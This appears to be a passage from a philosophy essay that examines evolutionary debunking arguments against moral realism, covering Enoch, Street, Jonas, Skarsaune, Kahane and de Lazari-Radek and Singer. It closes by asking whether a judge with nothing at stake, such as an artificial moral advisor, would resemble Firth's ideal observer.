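*The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (Enoch 2010) gives the best-known argument from survival. Enoch thinks that moral truths are independent of our attitudes, are not natural facts and cannot cause anything. This makes it hard for him to explain why people's moral beliefs ever match those truths. When two sets of facts match, usually one has caused the other, as the weather causes the reading on a thermometer, or one consists of the other. But on Enoch's view, moral truths can't cause beliefs, and believing something can't make it morally true.

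He therefore looks for a third fact that accounts for both sides, and describes his explanation as one of "pre-established harmony". The phrase comes from the philosopher Leibniz, who thought that mind and body stay in step because God set them going together, like two clocks showing the same time. Enoch's version needs no God:

1. Survival, or reproductive success, is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection favoured creatures whose attitudes led them to do what aids survival or reproduction.
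3. So evolved creatures tend to approve of things that really are somewhat good.

Suppose one of our ancestors felt that she ought to store food for the winter. The feeling spread because people who had it lived through more winters. If survival is good, she was also right, since storing food helped her survive. But the goodness of survival played no part in how natural selection spread the feeling, and she didn't have to recognize that goodness to have the feeling.

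The first premise is more modest than it may look. Enoch does not claim that survival outranks every other good or that it is good for its own sake, as Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains in a commentary on the paper. Survival might be good only because it makes other good things possible. Enoch can also allow that the world would be better without some particularly evil creatures.

*Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* includes the words "or reproductive success" when quoting the premise. If only survival were good, selection would have drawn the male antechinus, which dies after one breeding season, away from what is good. Adding reproduction avoids this problem but makes the premise easier to doubt. Most people would agree that it is good for a person to go on living, but it is much less obvious that having eight children is better than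 having two.

Enoch has to explain only a loose match between people's moral beliefs and the moral truth, because no realist thinks that people are always right about morality, and most think that sound moral judgement takes training. Later generations may have improved the match by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. Enoch thinks that even having no explanation would only make realism less plausible, since some facts may have no explanation.

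Some luck remains even if both premises are true, because goodness can't cause anything on Enoch's view and so can't be why evolution promotes survival. Lenman's *Deliberation, Schmeliberation* (2014) calls the result a happy cosmic coincidence and notes that Enoch himself concedes a miracle. Philosophical Disquisitions reports three replies. The first is that Enoch doubts evolution could have promoted anything other than survival and reproduction. The second is that he has reduced many coincidences, one for each true moral belief, to one. The third is that the same kind of luck lies behind our other evolved abilities, such as mathematics.

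The first reply doesn't help much, because showing that evolution had to promote survival doesn't explain why survival is good. The second is better, but it depends on how many moral truths are connected with survival. A reader's comment on the commentary explains the difficulty by comparing morality with mathematics. Mathematical truths are so tightly connected that a creature that grasped a few might work out many others. It is far less clear that anyone could work out the rest of morality from a few truths about reproduction. Further reflection might only develop the peculiarities of the human outlook, and so lead people away from the moral truth.

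### Wielenberg's argument from rights

Erik Wielenberg, another realist, chooses a different third fact. He suggests that certain cognitive faculties give moral rights to whoever has them. A creature also needs those faculties to believe in rights. So, as Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* summarises it, anyone who believes in rights has both the faculties and the rights. Evolution explains the faculties, and the faculties explain both the belief and its truth.

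Wielenberg's argument leaves less to luck than Enoch's does. If Wielenberg's assumptions are true, no creature could mistakenly believe that it has rights, whatever its ancestors were like. The lion-like people in Street's example would have rights as soon as they could think about them.

But he has to assume that rights exist and that they depend on these faculties. Moral Apologetics notes that he cites wide agreement on the second assumption, but objects that a sceptic about evolved beliefs could dismiss that agreement as part of the same illusion. Creatures with the same evolutionary history would probably agree whether or not their beliefs were true.

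The argument also vindicates fewer beliefs than it seems to. Evolution gave a slave owner the correct belief that he has rights. His slaves have the same faculties, so Wielenberg's assumption implies that he is wrong to deny that they have rights too. But nothing in the evolutionary explanation makes him likely to notice this mistake, and evolution may well have encouraged it.

### Jonas's step from purpose to goodness

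Enoch assumes that survival is good, whereas Jonas tried to argue for a similar claim in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, his book on ethics in an age of powerful technology. One of its headings describes a move "from the Problem of Purpose to the Problem of Value". *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, from the Center for Humans and Nature, explains how he makes that move.

Jonas begins by comparing a world with purposes to one without them. Nothing matters to anything in a world without purposes, so it is no different in value from nothing at all. What happens matters to a being with purposes. He thinks an infinite distance separates such a being from nothingness, and that having purposes is therefore good in itself, whatever they are.

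He then argues that life affirms itself by maintaining itself, and regards this self-affirmation as its own justification. He thinks we can recognise it as good because we too are living beings with purposes.

What is good in itself ought to exist, but this creates a duty to act only when a vulnerable being comes within someone's power. Jonas's example is a newborn baby, whose need for care gives its parents an obligation they did not choose and cannot decline. He extends the same responsibility to the rest of living nature, which modern technology has put within human power.

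If this reasoning worked, it would remove the coincidence that troubles Enoch, namely that evolution happens to promote something good. Any creature that evolved would have purposes, and goodness would come into existence along with those purposes.

The difficulty is in the first two steps. An organism's self-maintenance shows at most that it strives to continue, and striving for something doesn't make it good. A miser treats money as valuable in everything he does, but that doesn't make money any better. Jonas could reply that he is praising the capacity to strive, not whatever a creature strives for. But that capacity makes bad things possible as well as good ones. As the Center for Humans and Nature points out, nothing in an indifferent nature could suffer harm. The comparison with a purposeless world therefore shows that only purposive beings can gain or lose anything, not that a world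 with gains and losses is better than one with neither.

Jonas seems to have found this evident. VoegelinView cites the philosopher Lawrence Vogel's view that Jonas derived his understanding of being from an "intuitive certainty". Such certainty cannot help against a debunker, though it may be a respectable starting point in philosophy. Creatures descended from survivors would probably feel certain that life is good, whether or not it is. Jonas gives Enoch's premise a place in a larger theory of nature, but he assumes the premise where he would need to defend it.

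Jonas also wanted to protect more than survival. In *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology*, Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux (2020) distinguish two duties in his ethics. The first is to ensure that human beings exist in the future, and the second is to ensure that they can live in a truly human way, which includes being able to take responsibility. The French philosopher Paul Ricœur doubted that a philosophy of biology could support the second duty, since biology shows only that life has an interest in continuing.

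Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux answer that, for Jonas, the constant change that keeps an organism alive also opens it to the world and makes new forms of life possible. They leave open whether that is enough to ground ethics. It seems unlikely, because a line of parasites that evolves a better way to enter its hosts also goes beyond its earlier condition, and nobody has a duty to help it.

### Whether the argument is circular

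Enoch defends his premise by saying it is hard to deny. Lenman replies that creatures who evolved as we did would of course find it hard to deny. He calls the appeal "profoundly question-begging" because the credibility of such intuitions is what is in dispute. According to Klenk's *Third factor explanations and disagreement in metaethics* (2018), Street makes the same charge. Realists answer that nobody can explain why our beliefs about a subject are reliable without assuming that some of those beliefs are true. Vavova makes this point about perception.

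Parfit illustrated the realists' answer with a clock, in a passage that Katzke quotes. A whimsical despot might order you to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the correct time. You couldn't, but that wouldn't be evidence that the clock was wrong. Similarly, realists can't show that natural selection gave us some true moral beliefs without assuming that some moral beliefs are true.

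Parfit was right that the despot's demand is unreasonable. But suppose you learn that your host set the clock himself, and cared only about getting his guests to leave at a convenient moment. You could no longer look at the clock, see that it shows ten, and conclude that it must be right because it is ten. Debunkers think that learning how evolution shaped our values is like learning how the host set the clock. Whether Enoch may use his premise therefore depends on whether the evolutionary history has already undermined it, and Vavova and Street's defenders disagree about whether it has.

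Enoch's argument is still useful even if he may not use the premise to prove that our beliefs are reliable. Klenk notes that third-factor explanations are meant to explain the reliability of moral norms, not to justify them. Street claimed that a realist who accepts any relation between selection and moral truth must give a tracking account, but Enoch has described another relation. He shows that realism and evolution could both be true while we have a fair amount of moral knowledge, but he doesn't show that this is the case.

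But almost any evolved creature could construct a similar explanation. Darwin's hive-bee people might reason that the hive's prosperity is at least somewhat good, that selection favoured attitudes which promoted it, and that their sense of duty to kill their brothers therefore tends to be correct. Klenk gives the example of people with an evolved sweet tooth, who could explain why they are reliable judges of food by assuming that sweet food is best.

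The philosopher Folke Tersman proposes a test for telling good third-factor explanations from bad ones. On his view, the moral assumption must be supported by the beliefs the realist wants to defend, and these must include a rich and varied set on which people do not radically disagree. A disagreement is radical if it cannot be explained by faulty reasoning, lack of imagination or bad translation. Klenk argues that this test is no problem for realists, partly because recent ethnographic studies suggest that such a set exists. But even universal agreement would not answer a debunker, who expects people with common ancestors to agree, as the hive-bee people might.

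Katzke adds that Street doesn't have to show that adaptive beliefs and true ones differ, because nearly all realists already think so. He imagines one exception, a realist called Gabe who thinks that morality is whatever gives an evolutionary advantage. Gabe has no difference to explain, but he has to accept Social Darwinism. Enoch avoids Gabe's position by claiming only that survival is *somewhat* good. But the more he allows morality to differ from evolutionary advantage, the fewer of our moral beliefs his argument explains.

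### When one person's survival costs another's

Suppose you and I have the same fatal illness, and there is only one dose of the cure. Enoch's premise can mean that my survival is good for me, in which case I have a reason to take the dose. But you have just as good a reason to take it, and the premise does not imply that either of us should let the other have it.

The premise that survival is good can also mean that everyone's survival is equally good, so our claims to a medicine are equal. If you and your sister could each recover on half a dose while I needed all of it, I ought to let you both have it. But natural selection has probably left me with a strong wish to keep the medicine for myself or my own children. On this reading, the premise meant to vindicate evolved attitudes implies that one of the strongest of them is biased.

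The other two versions do little better. The rights Wielenberg appeals to might forbid me to steal the medicine if it belongs to you, but they don't settle who should have it if it belongs to nobody. Jonas accepted that life has to use other life to exist, so an organism's self-affirmation can't by itself show when the organism should stop using other life. His appeal to responsibility adds a consideration that the organism's own striving does not contain.

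### Street's Pain Dilemma

The badness of pain looks like a better answer to the argument than the goodness of survival. A person can doubt that a longer life would be good for him, but it is hard to doubt that a migraine is bad while having one. Street agrees that pain is among the strongest temptations to realism. A realist might say that evolution made us feel pain when something damages our bodies, and that pain is bad by nature. We would then know a truth about value that doesn't depend on our attitudes, and there would be no mystery about how we came to know it.

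Street focuses on the claim that a person's pain is a reason for that person to avoid or stop it. Realists often add that the pain is also a reason for others to help, but she thinks the first claim is harder to attack and that if it fails, the second will too.

Street defines pain as a sensation that the creature having it unreflectively takes to count in favour of avoiding, lessening or stopping it. This separates the sensation from the reaction to it. The two normally occur together, but after certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation as before and no longer mind it. By Street's definition, what they now feel isn't pain. In her Pain Dilemma, she argues that realists face a problem whether they accept or reject this definition.

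If a realist denies that being in pain involves minding it, then a person could be in pain without minding, or could even like it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. It is hard to believe that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to stop it. He should let the leg heal because he needs to walk, and losing a sensation he enjoys is, if anything, a small drawback of healing.

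A realist could insist that the sensation is still bad. Street then asks why nearly everyone dislikes such sensations, if people might just as well have enjoyed them. Evolution provides an obvious answer, because a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants. This explanation works equally well if the sensation isn't bad, so the realist faces the Darwinian dilemma again.

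If the realist instead accepts the definition, a sensation is a pain only when the creature is unreflectively inclined to treat it as bad. Street concludes that the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude, which realists deny.

### What realists claim about pain

Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, replies that Street's definition runs together four different states:

- disliking a sensation or feeling distress at it;
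- feeling pushed to get rid of it;
- believing that there is a reason to get rid of it;
- believing that it is bad.

Pain can't require either belief, because animals without concepts feel it. It may well require dislike, but realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel never claimed that the badness of pain was independent of whether people disliked it. Parfit thought that this dislike is at least part of what makes a sensation painful. On Skarsaune's account, realists deny that our beliefs or judgements make pain bad. Someone in agony who sincerely judges that the agony isn't bad is usually mistaken.

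Street can fairly respond that she counted unreflective tendencies as evaluative attitudes from the start, but her own example of Hitler, whose depravity depended on his values, shows why this isn't enough. To a realist, those values were part of what people were judging and did not set the standard for judging it. A sufferer's dislike can have the same role. It helps make the sensation a pain, but the principle that such sensations are bad may hold whatever anyone thinks of that principle. Lenman criticizes robust realism but allows that it is consistent with the view that only desirable states of consciousness are worth pursuing for themselves.

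The second half of the Pain Dilemma therefore fails against most actual realists, but Street can turn to the principle. Evolved creatures would probably believe that pain is bad even if it were not, so she can ask what entitles a realist to trust that belief.

Skarsaune considers both the possibility that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for whoever feels them, and the possibility that this is false, so his answer doesn't assume either. Suppose first that it is true. Evolution influenced our values largely by making useful things pleasant and harmful things painful, perhaps because this was an efficient way for genes to store information about what had helped our ancestors. People who took pleasure in nourishing food, sex and their children's welfare pursued these things harder and left more descendants. They also came to judge such things good. If pleasure is good, those judgements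 tend to be true, because the things are pleasant.

Evolution made the food pleasant to our ancestors, and the same change gave them a reason to eat it and a tendency to value it. This isn't a tracking account, since the food had no earlier goodness for them to detect. So this argument relies on less luck than Enoch's. If creatures on another planet evolved to enjoy eating gravel, gravel would be good for them in the same way.

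If pleasure is not usually good or pain not usually bad, then a great many ordinary beliefs are false, such as that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic. Realists would have to admit that most or many of our values are mistaken, but they would be right to admit it. Skarsaune holds that this is no objection to realism, just as it is no objection to a map "that it fits the terrain".

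This reasoning does not show which case we are in. A person who had taken the baobab pill could similarly say that it gave him a true belief if baobabs are native to Australia and a false one if they aren't, but that would not restore his justification.

The belief that pain is bad is easier to trust than the belief that survival is good. The person who took the pill has no evidence about baobabs except a conviction the pill produced. Someone with a burnt hand has the pain itself, and the way it feels seems to be what makes it bad. A debunker can reply that evolution would have made this seem obvious whether or not it were true, but it is hard to imagine what the mistake would be. Survival might be worthless to a person who gets nothing from it, but it is much harder to make sense of agony that felt exactly as it does now and was in no way bad for the sufferer. Whether a judge who had never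 felt pain could give it proper weight is a separate question.

Even so, the belief establishes only part of what a realist wants. Skarsaune's assumption concerns what is good or bad for the person who has the feeling, and he distinguishes this from the claim that everyone has a reason to prevent pain. If a man enjoys humiliating his rivals, the assumption implies that his enjoyment is usually good for him, but it implies nothing about whether he should humiliate them.

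Skarsaune acknowledges that some evolved tendencies, such as returning good for good and ill for ill, admiring altruism, and treating outsiders worse, have little to do with pleasure or pain. He argues that these influence us less strongly. Christian ethics rejects answering ill with ill, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject discrimination against outsiders. By contrast, hardly anyone can help thinking it bad to starve. This may answer Street's claim that *most* of our values would be off track. But the tendencies he regards as peripheral concern how people should treat one another, so his defence works better for prudence than for morality.

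### When something hurts, and whether hurting is bad

Selection has influenced which events cause pain, how much they hurt and for how long, but that doesn't mean it has determined whether pain is bad. If our ancestors had lived where burns were harmless, we might not find burns painful, but the pain would still be bad for anyone who did.

This distinction matters because selection does not make alarms accurate. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains why with what he calls the smoke-detector principle. People tolerate a detector that goes off whenever they burn toast because they want to be sure it will go off in a fire. Fear and pain may work the same way.

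Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. If it runs away, it loses *C*, whether or not a predator is there. If it stays, it loses *H* when there is a predator and nothing when there isn't. If *p* is the chance of a predator and running always works, the animal loses *pH* on average by staying. Running is therefore better whenever *pH* is greater than *C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the animal loses 200 units of energy by running and 20,000 in an attack, the threshold is 200/20,000, or 1%.

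Suppose the animal hears a hundred rustles, each with a 2% chance of being a predator. It loses 20,000 units if it runs every time and 40,000 on average if it ignores them all, because about two of the rustles will be predators. The animal does better to run every time, although about 98 of its flights are unnecessary.

The animal's fear is a poor guide to whether a predator is there, but a good guide to whether it should run. Enoch's argument needs only the second kind of accuracy, so a high rate of false alarms does not refute it. Likewise, someone whose ankle hurts badly after a harmless twist may wrongly conclude that it is broken, but he isn't wrong to think that the pain is bad. A false alarm hurts as much as a true one, but the suffering counts toward *C* only to the extent that it reduces the animal's fitness. Selection could therefore have left us with much more pain than we need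 to protect us.

The calculation changes when a precaution harms other people. Suppose a man meets a stranger who may be about to attack him, and he can prevent this by attacking first. With the same numbers, attacking is better for him whenever *p*, the chance that the stranger is dangerous, exceeds 1%, and near that threshold about 99 out of every 100 strangers he attacks are harmless. If an innocent stranger's injury counts as heavily as his own, at 20,000, the average loss is 200 + 20,000 × (1 − *p*) from attacking and 20,000 × *p* from holding back. Attacking first then causes the smaller loss only when *p* exceeds 50.5%. Selection would have raised the threshold from 1% only to the extent that hurting harmless strangers also reduced the attacker's own fitness, for example because their relatives took revenge.

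## Which values the argument reaches

A man who counts a stranger's injury as heavily as his own will sometimes hold back when natural selection would have favored attacking. Many people think he is right to weigh the injuries equally, although doing so would probably have left our ancestors with fewer descendants. In Step 4, the reason for distrusting values is that they arose from the demands of survival and reproduction, so the step might not apply to a value with some other source. Some philosophers therefore debunk only particular values and rely on the rest.

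### The case for universal benevolence

*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) makes a widely discussed argument of this kind. It begins with a problem that the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick could not solve. He thought it rational for each person to pursue only their own good (egoism), but equally rational to pursue the good of everyone (universal benevolence). When the two conflict, he saw no rational way to choose between them. Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason and, according to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, considered his greatest work a failure because of it.

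De Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolution gives us reason to favor universal benevolence over self-interest. Ancestors who put themselves and their kin first left more descendants, so we would feel that this was right whether or not it was. Universal benevolence is the principle that each of us should give anyone else's good as much weight as our own, unless that good is smaller, or harder to know or bring about. An ancestor who believed this would have spent time and food on strangers. Since selection should have worked against the belief, they conclude that people reached it by reasoning.

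They suggest that selection left us with reasoning that can work against our fitness because the useful parts of reason don't come without the rest. The ability that helped our ancestors solve practical problems also lets people do advanced mathematics and see that their own good matters no more than anyone else's. This is a version of the by-product reply that Street rejected, and it takes universal benevolence as the moral premise that is evident to reason alone.

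Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, objects that a belief isn't true just because selection didn't directly produce it. If belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of reasoning, that explains the belief without assuming it is true. One could say the same of advanced mathematics, which nobody doubts for that reason. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs, whereas the claim that something is self-evident has little support if other careful people don't find it so.

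De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite leading thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism as evidence that people converge on treating everyone's good alike. Crisp (2025) replies in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that these traditions mostly base kindness on roles and reciprocity, which is far from such impartiality. An egoist could also point out that the same traditions allow some self-love.

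### Whether selection explains egoism

Selection may not favour egoism either. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he wouldn't die for one brother but would for two, or for eight cousins. A full brother shares half his genes on average and a first cousin an eighth, so saving two brothers or eight cousins would preserve as many copies of his genes as his death would lose. Crisp argues that selection favours this sort of concern for kin, with some bias towards oneself, so egoism is at least as safe from debunking as universal benevolence.

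Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, concede that selection would not have favoured pure egoism, but deny that the two principles are equally far from what selection would favour. Someone who saves her own life can still have children or help her sisters, while someone who gives up her life for strangers usually reduces her fitness. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

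The philosopher Brad Hooker pointed out that some commonsense principles seem to escape debunking too. Most people think that people should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one, though this does nothing for the giver's genes. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that universal benevolence also supports giving the larger benefit. Hooker would need a rival principle that favoured the old relative over a stranger who would gain even more. They suspect that people hold such principles because they learned morality from their parents and elders, whose interests it serves.

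Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, identifies a better target than egoism. Universal benevolence already implies that I have some reason to promote my own good, because my good counts along with everyone else's. Egoism is the further claim that I have no other reasons, and pure egoists would probably have done badly in the small, close-knit groups in which our ancestors lived. Of these views, selection best explains the belief that I may give priority to my own good and my family's. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can direct their argument at that belief, which conflicts with impartiality far more often in ordinary life than strict egoism does.

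### Whether impartial concern is evolved concern extended

Kahane had already objected in 2011 that universal benevolence may have evolved roots. Perhaps selection gave us concern for relatives and neighbours, and reasoning extended it to everybody. If the original concern is suspect, then the universal benevolence derived from it is suspect too.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that selection would have produced concern for ourselves, our kin, people who might repay us, and other members of our group, which typically had no more than 200 people. It would not have produced concern for outsiders who could give nothing back. This is a good answer to the claim that selection explains the whole belief, because selection explains why we care about some people and not others, but not why anyone came to think that limit arbitrary. However, the wider concern is an extension of the original one,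 and their reply doesn't remove the suspicion from the original.

Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, argue that utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise everyone's well-being, could gain ground even if evolution undermines it. They suggest that its rivals stay closer to the evolved judgements, so we should lose more confidence in them. This works only if utilitarianism has some support of its own, because a conclusion that depends entirely on a discredited premise doesn't become more credible by being further from it. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, also argues that benevolence is open to debunking.

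### Whether anything is left to be impartial about

In his main objection, Kahane grants that the argument doesn't undermine universal benevolence. The principle requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. To act on it, we need to know, for example, that suffering is bad for people, and evolution explains that belief more easily than almost any other.

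In 2012 de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered that if evolution could debunk every theory of well-being, none would have an advantage over the others, and the usual arguments for and against each would still apply. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great and then discover that somebody brainwashed them all. They shouldn't resume the discussion, because they no longer have any reason to think he is great.

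Some views of the good life would be hard to explain by natural selection, such as the view that it consists of celibate communion with God, or of an aesthetic ideal of revelling in pain. If we trusted only values that evolution didn't shape, we might have to promote these ideals impartially and ignore suffering. Singer would probably object to this result, since he has argued for decades that we should reduce suffering.

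Kahane also argues that de Lazari-Radek and Singer can't treat well-being as a separate problem. An urge to put themselves first would not have helped our ancestors survive unless they also had some idea of what was good for them. Selection must therefore have favoured the urge and the idea together, so an argument that debunks one threatens the other.

Every defence of the belief that pain is bad seems to support favouritism too. If the badness of pain is evident on reflection, many people will say the same of a parent's special duty to her child. If realists may assume that pain is bad in a third-factor explanation, a defender of family loyalty may assume that loyalty is good. Kahane holds that debunking presupposes objective truth, so giving up realism would protect the belief about pain, but it would equally protect people's attachment to their own families. He concludes that the principle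 behind the targeted argument either undermines nearly everything or is too weak to undermine any firm conviction.

In a 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer denied that selection favoured the *belief* that pain is bad. They argued that pain already motivates us by the way it feels, so the belief would have given no further advantage. They contrasted it with the belief that incest is wrong, which could help restrain people who were tempted. Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, finds this unconvincing because most people already feel disgust at incest, just as most already dislike pain. The belief that pain is bad could also be a by-product of the dislike. If selection favoured the dislike for reasons unrelated to pain's badness, the belief still has a suspect source.

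Bramble (2017) defends the belief differently in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, suggesting that creatures hated pain before injuries were painful. Mutations then made injury hurt in some animals, which survived better because they avoided injury. On this account, selection didn't create the hatred of pain, so the hatred could be a response to pain's real badness. Bramble admits that the hatred and the link with injury could instead have evolved together, which would favour the debunkers. He thinks this unlikely because pain seems to deserve hatred in a way that an arbitrary unpleasant signal would not. But that appearance is part of what debunkers want to explain, and Bramble offers no independent evidence that the hatred came first.

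Jaquet's own solution combines objective moral truths with a subjective account of well-being, on which pain is bad for people because they dislike it. The belief that pain is bad can then be true even if evolution shaped the dislike. This avoids Kahane's dilemma, provided there is a good reason to treat morality and well-being differently. One reason is that a person's tastes plausibly help determine what is good for her, while an official's preference for her own village doesn't seem to determine what she owes people in the next village.

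Mogensen and MacAskill reply that debunking should reduce our confidence in a view but never to zero, and that a small chance that pain is bad can still guide action. In their example, someone can prevent two people from being electrocuted only by electrocuting one other person. She is 70% confident in utilitarianism, under which she should do it, and 30% confident in a theory that forbids using one person in this way. Under each theory, the better option scores 25 and the other scores 5. Weighted by her confidence, electrocuting the one scores 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 = 19, and refusing scores 11.

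Suppose debunkers then persuade her there is only a 30% chance that pain is bad. If pain doesn't matter, both options score 15 on both theories. The totals become 0.3 × 19 + 0.7 × 15 = 16.2 for electrocuting and 13.8 for refusing, so her choice stays the same. It would do so given any chance above zero that pain is bad, because the possibility that pain doesn't matter adds the same amount to both totals.

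This result depends on both theories ranking electrocuting people and refusing to do so equally if pain is neither good nor bad. If one of them forbids electrocuting people without their consent even when it does them no harm, doubt about pain can change the decision. Mogensen and MacAskill calculate that with such a theory and only a 10% chance that pain is bad, refusing scores 15.95 and electrocuting 14.05. Their argument shows that an impartial person can still make decisions despite doubts about well-being, but not that she knows what is good for anyone.

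### Deontology, retribution and speciesism

Dale and Saad mention other targeted arguments, which have different evolutionary premises. The psychologist Joshua Greene applies one to deontological intuitions, which forbid some acts even when they would do the most good. Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, but accept diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In Greene's explanation, our ancestors could hurt one another only at close range, so we evolved an alarmed reaction to hands-on violence that flipping a switch doesn't trigger.

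Isaac Wiegman argues against the intuition that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if punishing them does no good. He starts from the premise that this intuition comes from an evolved urge to retaliate, which would have protected our ancestors by deterring attackers, whether or not the attackers deserved to suffer. In later work, Jaquet traces the belief that human interests matter more than the similar interests of other animals to tribalism, our evolved tendency to favour our own group.

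Greene's argument depends on the further judgement that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills with his hands or with a switch. Anyone who accepts that judgement already has a reason to distrust the tendency to judge the two cases differently, and the evolutionary story mainly explains how the mistake arose. Wiegman's argument doesn't identify such a mistake, so it is closer to Street's and more open to Kahane's objection. It would be hard to accept Wiegman's argument and still trust the belief that pain is bad.

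Jaquet limits his argument better by adding that tribalism also produces racist beliefs, which we have other grounds for rejecting. If a tendency often misleads people on matters we can judge independently, we should trust it less on the matter in dispute. This follows Vavova's advice to debunk a little at a time. Even if such an argument succeeds, it may not settle how the moral standing of humans compares with that of AI systems. Dale and Saad note that someone who gave up the belief in human superiority might then have no view on that question.

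### What people in different societies approve of

All these arguments assume that selection influenced the content of people's values. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested a related prediction in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. People thought the behaviour good in 961 of the 962 cases where the records showed whether they thought it good or bad.

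In *Moral universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each behaviour. They again found most of the seven behaviours in most societies. Word counts are weaker evidence than the earlier readings, because they show that a topic comes up in descriptions of a society's morality, but not necessarily that people approve of the behaviour.

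These findings fit the view that selection for cooperation influenced human morality, but they also fit the view that every society faces similar problems and works out similar solutions. Since the researchers looked only for behaviour that their theory predicted, the results can't show how much of morality the theory doesn't cover. People who agree that helping relatives is good may still disagree about what to do when a relative's needs conflict with a stranger's.

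Even conclusive evidence that evolution influenced a value would not be evidence that the value is mistaken. The ethnographic records are as favourable to deference as to returning favours, so someone who thinks that one is a virtue and the other an evolutionary relic needs a moral argument. Universal benevolence was not among the seven, so the figures don't show how common it is.

### An ethic that begins with one's own survival

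The organic account begins with an organism's concern for its own survival, which is the concern selective debunkers trust least. Singer and de Lazari-Radek expect evolution to produce beings that strongly desire to survive and that value whatever improves their chances. Jonas traced the organism's interest in itself to metabolism, which is older than any evolved feeling about survival. But the belief that this interest gives anyone a reason to act is a human belief, and it is still open to debunking.

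A defender can answer that universal benevolence also gives your own survival some weight. But benevolence and self-interest conflict over how much priority it gets, as in a shipwreck case of Parfit's where you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live longer. Parfit thinks you have sufficient reason to save yourself, because your life matters greatly to you and the outcome would be only slightly worse. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that, considered impartially, the stranger's reason to want you to save her is stronger than your reason to save yourself. They dismiss the contrary intuition because they think its evolutionary origin already makes it suspect.

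Kahane's objection also applies to a combination of the organic account and universal benevolence. Universal benevolence is a rule for weighing one being's good against another's, but it leaves open what those goods are. The organic account has no such rule, but it does specify what is good for a living thing. Together they would require giving equal weight to everyone's viability. The objection still applies because the belief that survival is good is at least as easy to explain by selection as the belief that pain is bad.

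The organic account probably also couldn't produce the impartial half by itself. An organism that needs others has a reason to look after them, but only the ones it depends on. One could also generalise from one's own case and say that every living thing has a stake in its own life. But one could conclude from this either that each has reason to preserve itself or that each has reason to care about all. Only the second conclusion is impartial, and it requires the premise that one individual's good matters as much as another's.

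Parfit tried to argue from self-interest to impartiality. An egoist thinks it irrational to neglect a future pain merely because it is in the future. Parfit asked why it should matter who has a pain if it doesn't matter when the pain occurs. He came to think this argument had some force but was not decisive. It has less force against the organic account than against ordinary egoism, because the organic account can explain why my future pain differs from a stranger's pain. My life next winter will continue the same self-maintaining activity as my life today, while a stranger's life is a separate activity.

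Crisp, who once defended a version of Sidgwick's dualism, now finds self-interest less secure than benevolence. He imagines one planet whose rational inhabitants sacrifice value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no extra weight to their own good. The first group seems to him easier to accuse of irrationality. He also finds it increasingly plausible that there are only moments of consciousness and no self that lasts through them, which would make it hard to say whose good the egoist is promoting. Jonas's followers can't easily accept that view, since their theory starts with an individual that keeps itself in existence.

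An ethic that begins with one's own survival must therefore get its impartiality from another source. It can, because living beings can reason about more than their own survival. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, people have already recognised a moral truth that natural selection did not help them find, even though their own lives are precarious.

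## Whether a judge with nothing at stake would be less biased or blind

It is hard to judge a stranger's claim to water fairly when you need the same water. A non-precarious judge would never be in that position. According to step 5, it escapes the influence that makes human values unreliable. According to step 6, it is therefore less biased than a living judge, and not blind. The two steps look plausible partly because philosophers have described the perfect moral judge in similar terms.

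### The ideal observer

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with disapproval. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list his six conditions. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all these facts at once, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality*, by "disinterested" Firth meant "entirely lacking in particular interests", and by "dispassionate" he meant unable to feel any emotions.

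A being that doesn't have to maintain itself seems to be disinterested and dispassionate by nature. It has no life to protect, so it doesn't need water and has no use for hunger or fear, which human judges have to work against. Giubilini and Savulescu cite evidence that people who fear an outcome think it more probable than it is, that low blood sugar can make people aggressive, and that racist intuitions distort the judgements even of committed egalitarians. A judge that never feared for itself or had to eat would avoid some of these errors, though it could still be racist.

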